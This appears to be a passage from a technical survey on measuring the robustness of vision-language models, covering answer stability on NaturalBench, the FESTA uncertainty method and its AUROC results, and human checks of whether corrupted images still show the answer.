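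These figures can be combined with the flip rates that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96% of its answers after small changes to the image and GPT-4o kept 86%, so LLaVA is ahead on stability alone. But LLaVA's answers differed between the paired photographs only 41% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, so $S+D-1$ is 0.37 for LLaVA and 0.52 for GPT-4o. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different prompts and GPT-4o's flip rate comes from a small part of the benchmark.

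A model that repeats its answer may still have detected the difference between the photographs. The developers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two answers, and forced it to answer differently for the two photographs. GPT-4o was then right on both photographs for 94% of the questions, up from 65%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B for 86%, up from 39%. Guessing would give 50% under this rule. Changing the photograph usually moved the probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to overcome the model's bias toward an answer such as "yes".

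NaturalBench may be unfair to some models because its pairs were selected partly with CLIP, and many of the tested models, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP to encode images. The photographs in a pair also differ in more than the detail in question, so a model's answer may change for the wrong reason. The benchmark does not corrupt its images, but a tester could add the same fog to both photographs in each pair and count how many pairs the model still tells apart.

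### FESTA

Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, combine stability and sensitivity for a single question, to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. They create 56 equivalent versions of the question and its image, which should leave the answer unchanged, using mild blur, noise, grayscale, slight rotation and paraphrases. They also create 56 complementary versions, which should change it. If $S$ is the share of equivalent versions on which the model keeps its original answer, and $D$ the share of complementary ones on which it gives another, the uncertainty is

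$$U=-\ln S-\ln D.$$

A model with $S=D=0.9$ has an uncertainty of 0.21. A model that never changes its answer on the equivalent versions, and changes it on only 5% of the complementary ones, has an uncertainty of 3.0, although its agreement score would be perfect.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five models on 143 questions from BLINK and 100 from VSR, all about where objects are. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models.

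| Method | BLINK | VSR |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers over altered images | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Spread over altered images and reworded questions | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| FESTA | 0.86 | 0.88 |

This is a large improvement, but the complementary versions in these results change the question and not the image. For example, "Is the cat in front of the car?" might become "Is the cat behind the car?" A model could answer "yes" and then "no" without using the image. The main results therefore show that sensitivity helps to find errors, but not that the model responds to changes in the image.

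Bhattacharya and colleagues tried mirrored images on 20 questions about left and right. The average AUROC for three models was 0.82, compared with 0.72 when they changed the question instead. For Qwen2.5-VL it rose from 0.59 to 0.91, and for LLaVA-1.6 it fell from 0.66 to 0.57. These differences mean little with only 20 questions, because Qwen2.5-VL was right on 88% of the BLINK questions and so may have made only two or three errors among the 20.

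The method also depends on choosing versions of the image that are equivalent for the question being asked. Converting an image to grayscale doesn't change the answer to a question about position, but it can change the answer to a question about color.

### Having people answer from the corrupted image

Showing people the corrupted image and asking them the same question tests directly whether the content survived. They should not have seen the clean image, and they need a "can't tell" option. Several people should answer each question, with an agreement threshold such as the 70% that Tramèr and colleagues required. Half of the digits in that study were unaltered, and all 40 participants gave the same label to 98 of those 100, which showed that people could label clean digits reliably. Mixing in clean images would also reveal questions that are unclear even without corruption.

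Existing checks suggest that the assumption that corruption leaves the correct answer unchanged fails often enough to matter. In MM-R³, people judged that 14% of the restyled images had changed meaning, and in DriveBench, human scores fell by about a fifth under corruption.

The model's own behavior is a poor substitute for this check. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tested whether the sensitivity of InstructBLIP's output to changes in the image could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The AUROC was 0.5004, no better than chance.

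To save work, a tester can look for the corruption level at which the content disappears. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) applies blur, noise, compression and lower resolution together at increasing strength, and keeps the first version of each image that fails a recognition test. If people did the recognizing, the same search would give a limit for each type of question, perhaps lower for number plates than for cars. For captions, people can mark which claims in the clean image's caption they can still confirm from the corrupted image, and the tester can leave out the rest when comparing captions.

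The next table shows why the check is worth the effort. Two invented models each answer 100 questions about corrupted images, and people have sorted the questions by what is still visible in the image.

| What people answered from the corrupted image | Questions | Model A keeps its clean answer | Model B keeps its clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as from the clean image | 70 | 65 | 68 |
| Something else | 10 | 2 | 9 |
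| "Can't tell" | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Agreement score | | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Model B has a far higher agreement score, but almost all of its lead comes from the 30 questions where the clean answer was no longer the right one to give. On the other 70, model A keeps 93% of its answers and model B keeps 97%. If model A mostly declined to answer the 20 unreadable questions, it is probably the better choice for someone who will act on its answers.
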